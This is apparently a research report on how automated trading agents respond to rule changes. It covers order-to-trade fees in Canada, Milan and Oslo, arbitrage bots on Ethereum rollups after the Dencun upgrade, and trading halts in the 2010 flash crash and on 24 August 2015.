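The first term is the wider spread, which affects every order. The second is a fall in *price impact*, which is how far a large order moves the price against the investor who placed it.

| Order size | Change in cost, basis points | Change in cost, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +3.0 | +30 |
| $720,000 (the average) | +1.1 | +77 |
| $2.1 million | about 0 | about 0 |
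| $10 million | −1.5 | −1,500 |

Only the largest 7% of orders were above the break-even point of $2.1 million, but they made up about 45% of the value traded in the sample.

Large orders became cheaper because the fee made it more expensive for market makers to keep adjusting their offers in response to them. An institution usually splits a large purchase into many small trades, on average 118 over three hours. Market makers can infer from public data that a large buyer is active, then raise their offers and buy shares themselves. While an institutional order was under way, high-frequency market makers reversed about 32% of a normal-sized position within 15 minutes, compared with 22% at other times. Institutions whose earlier trades had been the most profitable benefited most from the fee, and their price impact fell by 28%.

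This finding is compatible with Malinova and colleagues' finding that prices moved further after each trade. They measured individual trades over five minutes, while Korajczyk and Murphy measured how the cost of a whole order grows with its size. Korajczyk and Murphy had no unaffected market for comparison, but an event that raised the cost of all orders by the same amount could not explain why the largest became cheaper. The regulator that had introduced the fee supplied the data and supported the research.

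The fee therefore shifted costs from the largest, best-informed institutions to investors who placed smaller orders. Some savers may have both gained and lost, because they trade a few shares themselves and also own part of a large fund.

### Milan's penalty for high ratios

Milan's exchange introduced its penalty on 2 April 2012, one day after Canada's change. It calculated each firm's order-to-trade ratio every day and charged €0.01 for each order above 100 per trade, rising to €0.02 above 500 and €0.025 above 1,000. A firm with 1,000 trades and 150,000 orders would pay for 50,000 of them, or €500. The exchange capped the penalty at €1,000 per firm per day, so a firm that reached the cap could send more orders that day at no extra penalty.

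Despite the cap, the average daily ratio across the exchange fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less, and the penalty soon raised almost no money. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) reports these figures from a CONSOB study. Only three of roughly 90 member firms had consistently exceeded the threshold before the change. Friederich and Payne suspect that these firms were less worried about the fee than about what CONSOB might do next if they ignored it. Italy did introduce a tax on high-speed trading the following year.

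To measure the effect on investors, Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 stocks of similar size and turnover from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium. They used a *difference-in-differences* method, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Their data cover the two months before the new rule and the two months after it.

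Italian spreads did not widen relative to the others, but *depth*, the amount on offer at a given price, fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. Suppose sellers offer 2,000 shares at each of €10.00, €10.01, €10.02 and so on. An investor who buys 5,000 shares pays €40 more than if all had cost €10.00. If depth falls by 30% at every level, the extra cost rises to €66, although the best price is still €10.00. An investor who buys 1,000 shares pays the same as before.

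The penalty gave firms a particular reason to withdraw offers that were further from the best price, because these rarely trade and so raise a firm's order count without adding many trades. Such offers matter to investors mainly when they want to buy or sell a large amount. Even at the best prices, the amount available to trade in the larger companies' shares fell by about 40%.

Milan's share of trading in these stocks fell from about 82% to 79%, but the move to other exchanges does not fully explain the loss of depth. Friederich and Payne found that depth across all the main exchanges combined also fell, possibly because the same few market makers supply orders to all of them.

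The comparison group makes this study stronger than the Canadian ones, but an event that affected only Italian shares that spring could still distort the result. Coupling could also distort it if market makers moved from Italian stocks to the comparison stocks, but depth in the comparison stocks barely changed, so this was probably not a large problem. Friederich and Payne could not see which firm had sent each order, so they inferred from CONSOB's figures that a handful of firms had caused the drop.

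In June 2012, the American trading venue Direct Edge introduced a similar scheme, which penalised firms with more than 100 messages per trade, but dropped it three months later. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the rule may have discouraged useful orders, such as offers at several price levels in shares that trade rarely.

### Oslo's exemptions

The Oslo exchange announced its fee in May 2012 and introduced it on 1 September. Firms had to pay 0.05 kroner for each message above 70 per trade, a stricter threshold than Milan's. But Oslo calculated the ratio over a month instead of a day, and it mainly counted orders that a firm cancelled or made worse within a second. It exempted orders that stayed unchanged for more than one second and changes that improved an order's price or size.

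These exemptions suit market makers. When a share price rises, a market maker raises both its buying and selling prices. The higher buying price does not count because it is an improvement for investors, and the higher selling price counts only if the previous offer was less than a second old. So at most about half of these changes count, even for a market maker that updates several times a second. A spoofer's orders are more likely to count if it cancels them almost immediately.

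The table below applies the three rules to two programs that each make 1,000 trades and send 150,000 messages a day. It assumes that 80% of the market maker's messages meet Oslo's conditions for exemption and that none of the other program's do. The Canadian figures leave out the charge per trade.

| Rule | Daily charge for the market maker | Daily charge for the other program |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | $33 | $33 |
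| Milan | €500 | €500 |
| Oslo | nothing | 4,000 kroner |

Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found no significant effect of the fee on spreads, depth or volatility in Oslo. Using data from May and September, they compared stocks that had attracted many messages per trade earlier in the year with stocks that had not. They also compared Oslo with the largest rival exchange for the same stocks. Spreads in Oslo narrowed slightly relative to the rival's, though the evidence for this is weak.

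With all adjustments included, the estimated effect on depth in Oslo is a fall of 48,000 kroner in the stocks with many messages. This is about 18% of the market's average depth that spring, roughly 270,000 kroner, and is close to Milan's 20% fall at the best prices. The margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be zero or considerably worse than Milan's. Simple averages show a smaller change, with depth falling by only 3% between the spring and the autumn in stocks whose ratio had exceeded 70 at some point in 2011. The evidence on spreads is more precise and shows almost no change.

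It is also unclear how much the fee constrained anyone. The exchange told Jørgensen and colleagues that no trader had yet paid it. They argue that traders adapted to avoid it, and point to 64 cases where a trader's ratio in a particular stock was above 50 in May. By September, the ratio in these cases had fallen by an average of 36%, while it had risen by 54% in the other cases. But unusually high or low ratios tend to move back toward the average even when no rule changes. The ratios also include messages that the exchange exempted, so some of these traders may never have been close to the real limit.

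### Why the design mattered

Milan and Oslo wanted to discourage orders that traders post only to cancel. Milan judged this by the total number of orders, although market makers also send many orders while doing useful work. Oslo considered how long an order lasted and whether a change improved it, measures closer to what investors care about.

The period over which an exchange calculates the ratio also affects whether a trader pays. Suppose a market maker sends 40 orders per trade on most days and 150 on a day with important news. Over the month, its ratio stays far below Oslo's limit even without the exemptions. Under Milan's daily rule, it has to either pay on the day of the news or update its prices less often, when outdated prices are most dangerous.

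Oslo's fee was also easier to plan for. Firms had three months' notice and a fixed price, and could check their own ratio as the month went on. In Canada, the price of a message depended on what the other firms did.

Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its design, and Direct Edge's experience supports this. But three countries are too few to isolate the effect of the exemptions. The Italian firms were also under pressure from their regulator, and Oslo's fee may have had little effect. Jørgensen and colleagues overstate the contrast when they say spreads in Italy rose by 15%. Friederich and Payne found that spreads widened by similar amounts in Italy and in the comparison countries, so the penalty was probably not the cause.

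### Uniform limits on other agents

Online marketplaces and AI suppliers often impose *rate limits*, which cap how many requests an agent can make in a given time. A uniform limit mainly affects the busiest agents, some of which are busy because many others depend on them. Suppose 95 shopping agents each make 10 requests a minute, and one price-comparison agent makes 1,000 on behalf of thousands of shoppers. A limit of 100 requests a minute cuts total traffic by 46%, and only the comparison agent has to change its behaviour. A manager who looks only at traffic will consider the limit a success, even though the shoppers receive outdated prices. A minimum fee per transaction on a blockchain could have a similar effect if it discourages useful bots along with wasteful ones.

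One way to protect useful agents is to exempt those with a recognised role. Canada gave registered market makers some exemptions, but these did not cover high-frequency firms that did the same work without registering. CIRO, the regulator's successor, later proposed abolishing the discount for market makers, according to Mondaq's *CIRO's Proposed Integrated Fee Model*, but its final *Integrated Fee Model* (2025) keeps the message fee and changes the discount instead. Oslo exempted useful conduct, whoever was responsible for it. This also covers newcomers, but the rule-setter has to define useful conduct in terms that a computer can check.

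Agents can then adapt to the definition. A program in Oslo could leave a misleading order in place for 1.1 seconds instead of half a second, and the exchange would no longer count it. But the order would be open to other traders for longer, so its owner would run a greater risk of having to trade. An exemption is harder to abuse if qualifying for it exposes the agent to a real risk like this. An AI supplier that exempted any agent describing its work as a public service would have no such protection, since an LLM agent could read the rule and add the description to every request.

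## Cheaper blockchain transactions and arbitrage bots, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, an upgrade called Dencun cut the cost of transactions on several networks that build on the Ethereum blockchain, often to less than a cent. This was the opposite of the stock exchanges' message fees of 2012, which made it more expensive for trading software to act. Ordinary users transacted more, but arbitrage bots, which profit from price differences between markets, increased their activity much faster. By early 2025, they used over half the capacity of two large networks. These bots follow fixed strategies that their owners write. Every transaction is public, so researchers can see what each program does, but they have to infer from its behaviour whether it is an arbitrage bot.

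### Networks, fees and arbitrage

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. New transactions join it in batches called blocks. The Ethereum blockchain also stores programs, and a transaction can run one, for example to exchange one digital currency for another. Ethereum measures the work this takes in *gas*. The sender pays for each unit of gas in gwei, which are billionths of an ether, Ethereum's own currency. When people want more gas than the blocks can hold, the price rises.

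Ethereum handles only about 12 transactions per second (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025, *First-Spammed, First-Served*). Base, Arbitrum and Optimism are *rollups*, secondary networks that process transactions on their own computers and post a compressed record to Ethereum for security. Their users pay a fee that covers the processing and a share of the posting. Before Ethereum's Dencun upgrade, posting made up most of the fee. Dencun gave rollups cheap, temporary storage for their records, called blobs, and the total fee fell below one cent.

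Much of the trading on these networks takes place in *pools*, programs that hold two currencies and set a price based on how much of each they hold. A large purchase in one pool raises the price there but not in the others. If a currency then costs $100 in one pool and $101 in another, a bot can buy in the first and sell in the second within a single transaction. Its trades bring the two prices together, so the first bot to arrive takes the profit.

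### Hundreds of failures for each success

On Ethereum, arbitrage bots usually work out a profitable trade before they send a transaction. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) found that 95.8% of bot transactions that contacted an exchange on Ethereum led to a trade, compared with 52.6% on Arbitrum, 12% on Optimism and 6.3% on Base.

Bots on the rollups fail more often partly because rollups keep pending transactions private, which protects users from others who would trade ahead of them. A bot can therefore detect a large purchase only after the network has published the block, when a rival may already have taken the profit. To be first, the bot has to get its own transaction into the same block, just behind the purchase, which means sending it before it can tell whether there will be a purchase.

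*MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published in 2025 by Flashbots, a company that develops auctions for arbitrage bots, analyzes one such bot. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from a transaction's position in the order.) Each of the bot's transactions reads the prices in dozens of pools, trades if it finds a profitable route, and otherwise stops. The bot failed about 350 times for every success and used about 132 million gas per success, while a simple arbitrage between two pools can take as little as 200,000.

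Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, classified 4,365 arbitrage bots on Base by whether they looked for a profitable route before sending a transaction or while it was running. Bots that searched many pools during the transaction, called *probing bots* here, made 23% of the successful trades and 95% of the 986 million failed attempts between June 2025 and February 2026.

Data on other networks mostly cover *reverts*, failed transactions that the network undoes but the sender still pays for. Gogol and colleagues found that the revert rate across five rollups rose from about 5% before Dencun to over 10% afterwards, while Ethereum's stayed near 1%. About 80% of the reverted transactions were attempts to swap currencies. But the revert rate misses most probing on Base and Optimism, where a probe that finds nothing ends without reverting. On Base, only 0.58% of the largest bots' transactions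 made a trade, and only 0.005% reverted.

### How many attempts one prize supports

Suppose an arbitrage opportunity is worth $10 and each attempt to catch it costs 10 cents. If all the bots together send 50 attempts, each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of winning and is worth 20 cents on average, so it pays to send more. At 100 attempts, the average winnings equal the fee and entry stops. If the fee falls to one cent, entry stops at 1,000 attempts. In general,

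number of attempts = prize / fee per attempt

The bots spend $10 in total either way. A tenfold fee cut therefore does not raise their profit or the network's revenue from them, but the network has to process ten times as many of their transactions. A forecast based on the direct effect would wrongly predict higher profits, because it would count each bot's lower fees but not the other bots' extra attempts, which eliminate the gain.

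The formula needs a small correction because sometimes every attempt comes before the opportunity appears. If S attempts and one opportunity occur in random order, the opportunity is equally likely to be in any of S + 1 positions, and no attempt follows it if it is in the last one. So each attempt wins with probability 1/(S + 1), and entry stops at 99 or 999 attempts instead of 100 or 1,000.

In *Timing Games*, Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026) studied bots that can also choose when to send their attempts. They proved that the expected total number of attempts always lies between prize/fee − 1 and prize/fee, and that no bot makes a profit on average. This holds with as few as two competitors, which is relevant to Base, where Flashbots traced over 80% of the probing to two operators. However, in an online discussion of their study, Wu and Öz said that real bots on Base seem to keep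 a large surplus, which would mean that competition had not pushed the number of attempts all the way to the limit.

### Capacity and the minimum price

The simple formula takes the fee as given, but bots also affect the fee by filling up blocks. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, built a model that includes this. A network chooses its block capacity and a minimum gas price. Ordinary users want less gas as the price rises. Their trades create the arbitrage opportunities, so the total prize grows in proportion to the gas they use. Anyone can run a bot, and bots enter until the expected winnings of one more attempt equal its cost:

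prize / (S + 1) = gas per attempt × gas price

The gas price stays at the minimum if the block has room for everyone. Otherwise, it rises until the users and bots still willing to pay just fill the block.

The table below applies the model to the values from Wang and colleagues' illustrations. Users want 1,200 − 6 × price units of gas, each unit they use adds 5 to the prize, an attempt takes 20 units, and the minimum price is 20.

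| Block capacity | Gas price | Users' gas | Bots' gas | Bots' share of the added capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 120 | 480 | 0 | – |
| 900 | 59 | 848 | 52 | 12% |
| 1,200 | 28 | 1,034 | 166 | 38% |
| 1,330 | 20 | 1,080 | 250 | 64% |

Gas is too expensive for any bot at capacities up to 480. With each later expansion, the price falls and bots take a larger share of the new space. Beyond 1,330, the price cannot fall further, so extra capacity stays empty. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network should stop expanding before this point because the last additions do little for users.

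By contrast, raising the minimum price from 20 to 40 in the largest of these blocks reduces the bots' gas by 60%, from 250 to 100, and the users' gas by only 11%, from 1,080 to 960. The higher price makes each of the bots' attempts more expensive and discourages some of the trades they exploit.

Wang and colleagues also used the model to test the fear that bots will eventually absorb all growth. They found that if users' demand and capacity grow together, the bots' share rises at first and then levels off. In the model, bots never reduce the network's fee revenue and often raise it, even when they crowd out users. This helps explain why a network might be slow to act.

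### Growth on Base, 2024 to mid-2025

Base raised its capacity roughly tenfold soon after Dencun and kept expanding it. Wang and colleagues found that by June 2025, gas used by probing bots had grown 184-fold since Dencun, while all other gas use had grown 11.4-fold. The bots' growth was so high partly because they started from very little. They used 37% of Base's gas shortly before mid-June 2025, which, given these growth figures, implies a share of roughly 4% at the time of Dencun.

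According to Solmaz and colleagues, arbitrage bots used 51% of the gas on Base in the first quarter of 2025 but paid only 23% of the fees. On Optimism, they used 55% of the gas and paid 17% of the fees. Most users pay extra for an early place in the block, while a bot waiting for other people's trades can do well near the end.

Flashbots looked at the months when the bots gained most, during a boom in joke currencies known as memecoins. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base's total use rose from 15 million to about 26 million gas per second, but use by everyone except probing bots stayed at around 12 million. Other use began to grow again after the boom faded. Flashbots also has an interest in the problem, because it proposes its own kind of auction as the remedy. Wang and colleagues estimate that bots absorbed about half of the added capacity over the longer period from Dencun to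 early 2025.

The bots also raised costs for people not involved in arbitrage. Flashbots argues that the bots' constant demand kept fees higher than they would have been with users alone. Several companies that index blockchain data, including Etherscan, announced that they would end free access to Base data because the network's transaction volume made their infrastructure too expensive. App developers who relied on free access would have to pay or go elsewhere. Etherscan's decision also covered networks outside the Ethereum system, such as Avalanche, so the bots on Base were probably only part of the reason.

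### Base tries to push the bots back

On 18 June 2025, Base cut its capacity target from 70 million to 50 million gas per block. Over the next 30 days, the probing bots used 34% less gas than in the 30 days before the cut, and other users used 24% less. The bots' share of the total fell only from 37% to 34%, so much of the reduction came from ordinary users.

Even the 34% is hard to attribute entirely to the lower capacity. Wu and Öz counted 309 active probing bots in mid-June and 125 in early July, and they think a boom in AI-themed currencies was ending. Base also made another rule change during the 30 days, introducing *Flashblocks* on 7 July. These divide each two-second block into ten 200-millisecond slices and fix the order of transactions slice by slice. The early slices have little room, so a transaction that reads dozens of pools may not fit, and a rival whose transaction needs less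 room can take the profit first.

Flashblocks reduced the number of probing bots, but not their total number of failed attempts. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before and after the change and found that the number of probing bots fell from 782 to 157. The bots that left had made the heaviest transactions, with a median of 57 price readings before a trade. Failed attempts by probing bots rose slightly, from 68 million to 71 million, because each remaining bot sent over four times as many per week. But the share of Base's gas used by all arbitrage bots' failed attempts fell from between a third and a half to about 15%, because each attempt used less gas.

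In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) estimate that Flashblocks reduced the extra fee that competitive bots pay for an early place by 59%. They also report that Base's overall revert rate rose from 7.8% in June to 11.4% in August 2025, but they don't attribute this to the new rule. A manager who tracked only the revert rate would have missed the large drop in gas used by failed transactions. In November 2026, Base replaced the slices with full blocks every 200 milliseconds.

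Base then introduced a minimum price of 0.0002 gwei per unit of gas on 4 December 2025 and raised it repeatedly over the following weeks, according to its *Configuration Changelog*. Base gives spam prevention as one reason for the minimum. The table shows Wang and colleagues' comparisons of daily gas use before and after each step.

| New minimum price | Date | Probing bots' gas | Other gas |
|---|---|---|---|
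| 0.0002 gwei | early December | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 gwei | mid-December | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001 gwei | late January | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002 gwei | early February | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005 gwei | late February | −20% | −3% |

The probing bots' average gas use fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026. Their share of Base's gas fell from 27% just before the first step to about 10% after the last, and mostly stayed below 10% from March to June.

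The minimum rose 25-fold between the first step and the last. If it had been the whole price and the prizes had stayed the same, the entry formula would predict 96% fewer attempts. Attempts fell less than that partly because a minimum has no effect when the market price is already above it. In early 2025, for instance, bots on Base paid a median of 0.0047 gwei, almost as much as the final minimum. The prizes also changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile markets created more opportunities during the third and fourth steps, and Wu and Öz note that trading shrank in late December, which would exaggerate the effect of the second step. Base also raised its capacity target in December, from 60 million to 62.5 million gas per block (The Cryptonomist, 2025).

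The minimum price mainly removed bots that sent many attempts for small gains. Bots kept probing heavily where the trades were valuable enough to cover the cost of failed attempts. One participant in the online discussion asked why Base did not raise the minimum another tenfold, since a basic transfer of digital dollars would still cost about 0.4 cents. Wu and Öz agreed that this would eliminate probing, and with it about 95% of the failed attempts in their data. The other 5% come from bots that choose a specific trade in advance and lose the race for it. Those failures could increase if probing bots switched to choosing trades in advance.

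### The fee cut and the capacity increases

Dencun reduced the part of the fee that covers posting records to Ethereum. The capacity increases affected the part that covers processing, which rises as the rollup's own blocks fill up. If Base had kept its old capacity, the bots' extra attempts would have filled the blocks and raised the processing price until further attempts were no longer profitable. The most likely explanation is that Dencun made blind attempts affordable, and that the added capacity let them grow to half of the network's activity.

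The timing fits this account. Revert rates rose on several rollups soon after Dencun, but the bots' gas use on Base grew as Base raised its capacity. Wang and colleagues found that, over 912 days, a 1% higher capacity target was associated with 1.64% more probing gas. Part of this correlation may run the other way, because Base's operators had more reason to raise capacity when blocks were full. On Optimism, which also raised its capacity after Dencun, other use showed no consistent growth, so most of the new space went to bots.

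Arbitrum seems to offer a test of whether lower posting costs alone let bots dominate a rollup's gas use, since it received the same cut in those costs but left its capacity unchanged. Arbitrage bots used only 7% of its gas in the first quarter of 2025, so the lower costs were not enough by themselves.

The comparison cannot show that capacity made the difference, because Arbitrum differed in several other ways, any of which could have discouraged probing. It already had a minimum price of 0.01 gwei, about 20 times the median that bots paid on Optimism. It processed transactions in order of arrival, so a bot could not pay a low fee to wait at the end of a block. It also produced a block every quarter of a second instead of every two seconds, which left less time for price differences to build up.

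Arbitrum also changed its rules in April 2025, when it began to auction a 200-millisecond head start so that bots could pay to be first instead of sending many copies of the same transaction. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, found that repeated attempts then fell relative to four other networks. On Arbitrum alone, they were roughly 35% to 45% lower after adjusting for trading volume and fees. Comparisons with Base after that date combine the effects of the auction and of capacity.

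From September 2025 to April 2026, the contrast was reversed, and probing bots took a larger share of gas on Arbitrum than on Base on most days, although Arbitrum had still not raised its capacity. Base had Flashblocks by the autumn of 2025 and a minimum price from December. Arbitrum doubled its minimum price in January 2026. Over the following 90 days, the bots' gas use fell by 23% and other gas use by 16%. Three short-lived programs, two of them from the same operator, accounted for 45% of February's probing gas. When so few operators account for so much activity, one operator's decision can temporarily hide the effect of a rule.

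### Bots that learn

Of the 174 bots active on Base both before and after the Flashblocks rule change, 167 kept the same basic method. The population adjusted mainly because some bots disappeared and others took their place. The same happened in September 2025, when the launch of two new currencies attracted a wave of probing bots. Of the 504 active over four weeks, 464 appeared and vanished within that time.

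Learning agents could stay in the market and adjust gradually, sending more attempts after a fee cut and fewer after a fee rise. Because they make thousands of attempts a day, they might adjust quickly, although their rivals would be adjusting too.

Learning agents might also learn to hold back, like the Q-learning bidders that settled on low bids in simulated advertising auctions. In the random-order model, a single operator without rivals would earn the most by sending √(prize/fee) − 1 attempts, because each further attempt adds little to its chance of success. For a $10 prize, that is 9 attempts at 10 cents each and about 31 at one cent. If agents held back as a group, a tenfold fee cut would therefore roughly triple their attempts instead of multiplying them by ten. But such restraint would be fragile. At the lower fee, the group would keep over $9 of each $10 prize, and anyone could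 start a new bot to compete for it.

LLM agents that write and test code could have an updated bot ready on the day a published rule change takes effect. If these agents also make bots cheaper to develop, more people could enter when a new opportunity appears, and waves like the one in September 2025 could become larger.

Bots could also exploit the way a network defines unwanted activity. Flashbots counts a transaction as spam only if it reads prices repeatedly without transferring any currency, and it acknowledges that bots could easily evade this definition by making a transfer. A special charge for probing would give them a reason to do so. A minimum gas price is harder to evade because it applies to every transaction.

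## Automatic trading halts, from the 2010 flash crash to 2016

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event now called the flash crash. Although no rule change caused it, the crash shows how trading programs that react to one another can amplify a shock, and it led the exchanges to adopt a rule that pauses trading in any share whose price moves too far too quickly. This rule halted trading 1,278 times on 24 August 2015. The agents in this section are trading programs that predate LLM agents. Regulators found out how the main selling program in the 2010 crash worked, but researchers know the other programs only from their trades and from interviews with the firms that ran them.

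### A seller that ignored the price

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report of the SEC and the CFTC, the American futures regulator. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

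Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, which hold contracts only briefly. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Each resale raised the trading volume, and the selling program responded to higher volume by selling more, although no one had appeared who would buy the contracts and keep them.

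The small model of coupling from the beginning of this report fits this case. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract that the program sells then changes hands k more times. If S is the number that the program sells per minute, sales settle where

S = 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + k) × S]

which gives S = 900/[1 − 0.09 × (1 + k)]. Without any resale, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales it sells about 1,960, and with eight about 4,740. Above roughly ten resales, the coupling strength passes 1 and sales grow every minute until the order is complete. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, but volume was also high for other reasons, so this figure does not reveal how often each contract changed hands.

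Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders because they bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small. These accounts handled about a third of all volume on the earlier days. Their combined net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of the slower market makers never exceeded 1,500. Neither group was willing to hold anywhere near the 75,000 contracts in the order.

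Shortly before the price reached its low, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the price fell further. But the statistical relation between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. A supervisor looking for abnormal behavior among fast traders would have found little to act on. The records cover only completed trades, so they do not show how quickly these traders withdrew their unfilled offers.

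The fall spread to the stock market through traders who bought the cheap futures and sold shares or funds at the same time to profit from the price difference. The gap between long-term selling and buying of the E-mini had grown to about 30,000 contracts, and these traders absorbed most of it. This was a cascade because their trades carried the pressure of one large futures order to hundreds of stocks.

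### The five-second pause

By 2:45:28 p.m., traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Its safeguard triggers a pause when a chain of *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. An auction then set a new price, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

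The selling program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the price began to recover, so the recovery did not come from the program finishing its sales. The pause may have helped by giving buyers time to return, but we cannot tell from a single pause whether the price would have recovered without it.

The pause applied only to futures, and many shares kept falling after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. More than two minutes after the futures reopened, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, points out that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had slowed its own trading in Accenture, and that orders then went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. In their joint report, regulators did not treat this as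 a dominant cause of the crash, but it was a reason to make any future halt apply on all exchanges at once.

### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The exchanges first introduced simple circuit breakers for individual shares, then replaced them in 2013 with a rule called *Limit Up-Limit Down*. The rule sets a band around each share's reference price, normally its average price over the last five minutes, and forbids trades outside that band. In 2015, the band was 5% either side of the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most other securities. These widths doubled in the first 15 and last 25 minutes of the trading day, when prices usually move most.

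If a large company's reference price is $100 at 11 a.m., its shares can trade between $95 and $105. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95, trading stops on every exchange for at least five minutes unless, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers cancel their offers. The exchange that lists the shares then holds an auction to reopen trading.

The rule treats each security separately, which suits a mistaken order or a sudden rumour about one company. In an NYSE report, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) consider it largely successful in such cases. Before August 2015, however, it had never been tested in a market-wide fall.

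### The morning of 24 August 2015

Asian and European shares had fallen sharply before American markets opened that Monday, and E-mini futures had already fallen by their 5% limit. According to the SEC's research note on the day, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 (SPY) opened 5.2% below Friday's close at 9:30 a.m. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 but back above its opening price by 9:40.

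Many shares had no opening price on the NYSE during those ten minutes. NYSE staff help set opening prices on volatile days, and by 9:35 trading had opened there in only 38% of its listed S&P 500 companies. These shares were already trading on other exchanges, though with few orders.

Unusually many sell orders arrived as buyers withdrew. Wilson and colleagues found that in the first half hour, market order volume on the NYSE was 6.5 times its July average. Over the whole day, 79% fewer SPY shares were on offer at the best prices than in July.

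Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, were affected most. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of the 1,278 halts affected 327 funds and similar products, while 80% of such products never halted. A typical day had 39 halts. In InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs*, the analyst Dave Nadig calculated that one fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts traded below $50, although its holdings were never worth less than $71. InvestSMART reported that another large fund, IVV, fell by as much as 26%, while the S&P 500, which it tracks, fell by up to 5.3%.

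### How one missing price removes another

Market makers' programs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If a fund trades at $93 and the shares it holds are worth $95, a program can buy the fund, sell those shares and earn $2 with little risk. To do this, the program needs a current price for every important share in the fund and must be able to sell those shares.

Suppose a fund holds $100 of stock at Friday's close, with $10 in each of ten companies. On Monday, seven of the stocks open 5% lower and are together worth $66.50. The other three have not opened or are halted. If they are also down 5%, the fund is worth $95, and $93 is a good price for a buyer. If they are down 20%, the fund is worth $90.50, and a program that pays $93 loses money.

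The program may therefore bid only $88, or stop bidding. It also cannot sell the three missing shares to limit its risk. On 24 August, separate restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares) applied to more than 2,000 securities and made it harder to sell many of the others. Investors' sell orders keep arriving. If the fund opened at $95 with a 10% band, trading stops once its price has stayed at $85.50 for 15 seconds.

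The fund itself then has no price, and exchanges automatically halt trading in options on it. A program that was using the fund to value a similar fund, or to offset the risk of holding one, can no longer do so. It may widen the gap between its buying and selling prices for the similar fund or stop trading it, which makes a halt in that fund more likely.

A program that normally trades on gaps of a few hundredths of a percent may also switch itself off when a gap is ten times larger than any it has seen, because it treats the gap as a data error. Wilson and colleagues think this probably happened on 24 August. The safeguard makes sense for one firm, but if many firms use it, their programs all stop trading when the fund most needs buyers.

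This account relies heavily on interviews that the consulting firm McKinsey conducted with market participants for the NYSE. Market makers had an interest in blaming the rules for their withdrawal, and the NYSE had an interest in playing down its late openings, which Wilson and colleagues call a secondary factor at most.

Trading data support parts of this account. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (2016), Gerig and Murphy, two SEC economists, ranked 926 funds by several characteristics and compared the top and bottom quarters. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in available orders were five times as likely. Funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least, and this link remained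 after Gerig and Murphy accounted for volume and available orders. The link fits the account of missing share prices, but investors who wanted to cut their American holdings quickly would also have sold these funds first.

Missing prices cannot be the whole explanation. In *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (2015), Nadig notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index had as large a discount as IVV, although it held no NYSE-listed shares. All its holdings had opened on time. SPY and VOO, two other S&P 500 funds, held the same companies as IVV, but their prices stayed fairly close to the futures. Late openings affected all three S&P 500 funds equally, so the differences between them must have come from something else, such as the number of sell orders or of remaining market makers.

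### Halts that stopped prices from recovering

More than 60% of the halts came while prices were rising, which the rule itself helps to explain. During the first 15 minutes of trading, a fund could fall by 10% before reaching its limit. At 9:45 the band narrowed to 5%, so a fund that had fallen from $100 to $90 would reach its upper limit at $94.50, less than halfway back.

Wilson and colleagues report that 88% of the upward halts came after the bands narrowed at 9:45. Combined with the share of halts that were upward, this implies that just over half of the day's halts interrupted a price rise after 9:45. Fifty halts occurred at 9:45 itself.

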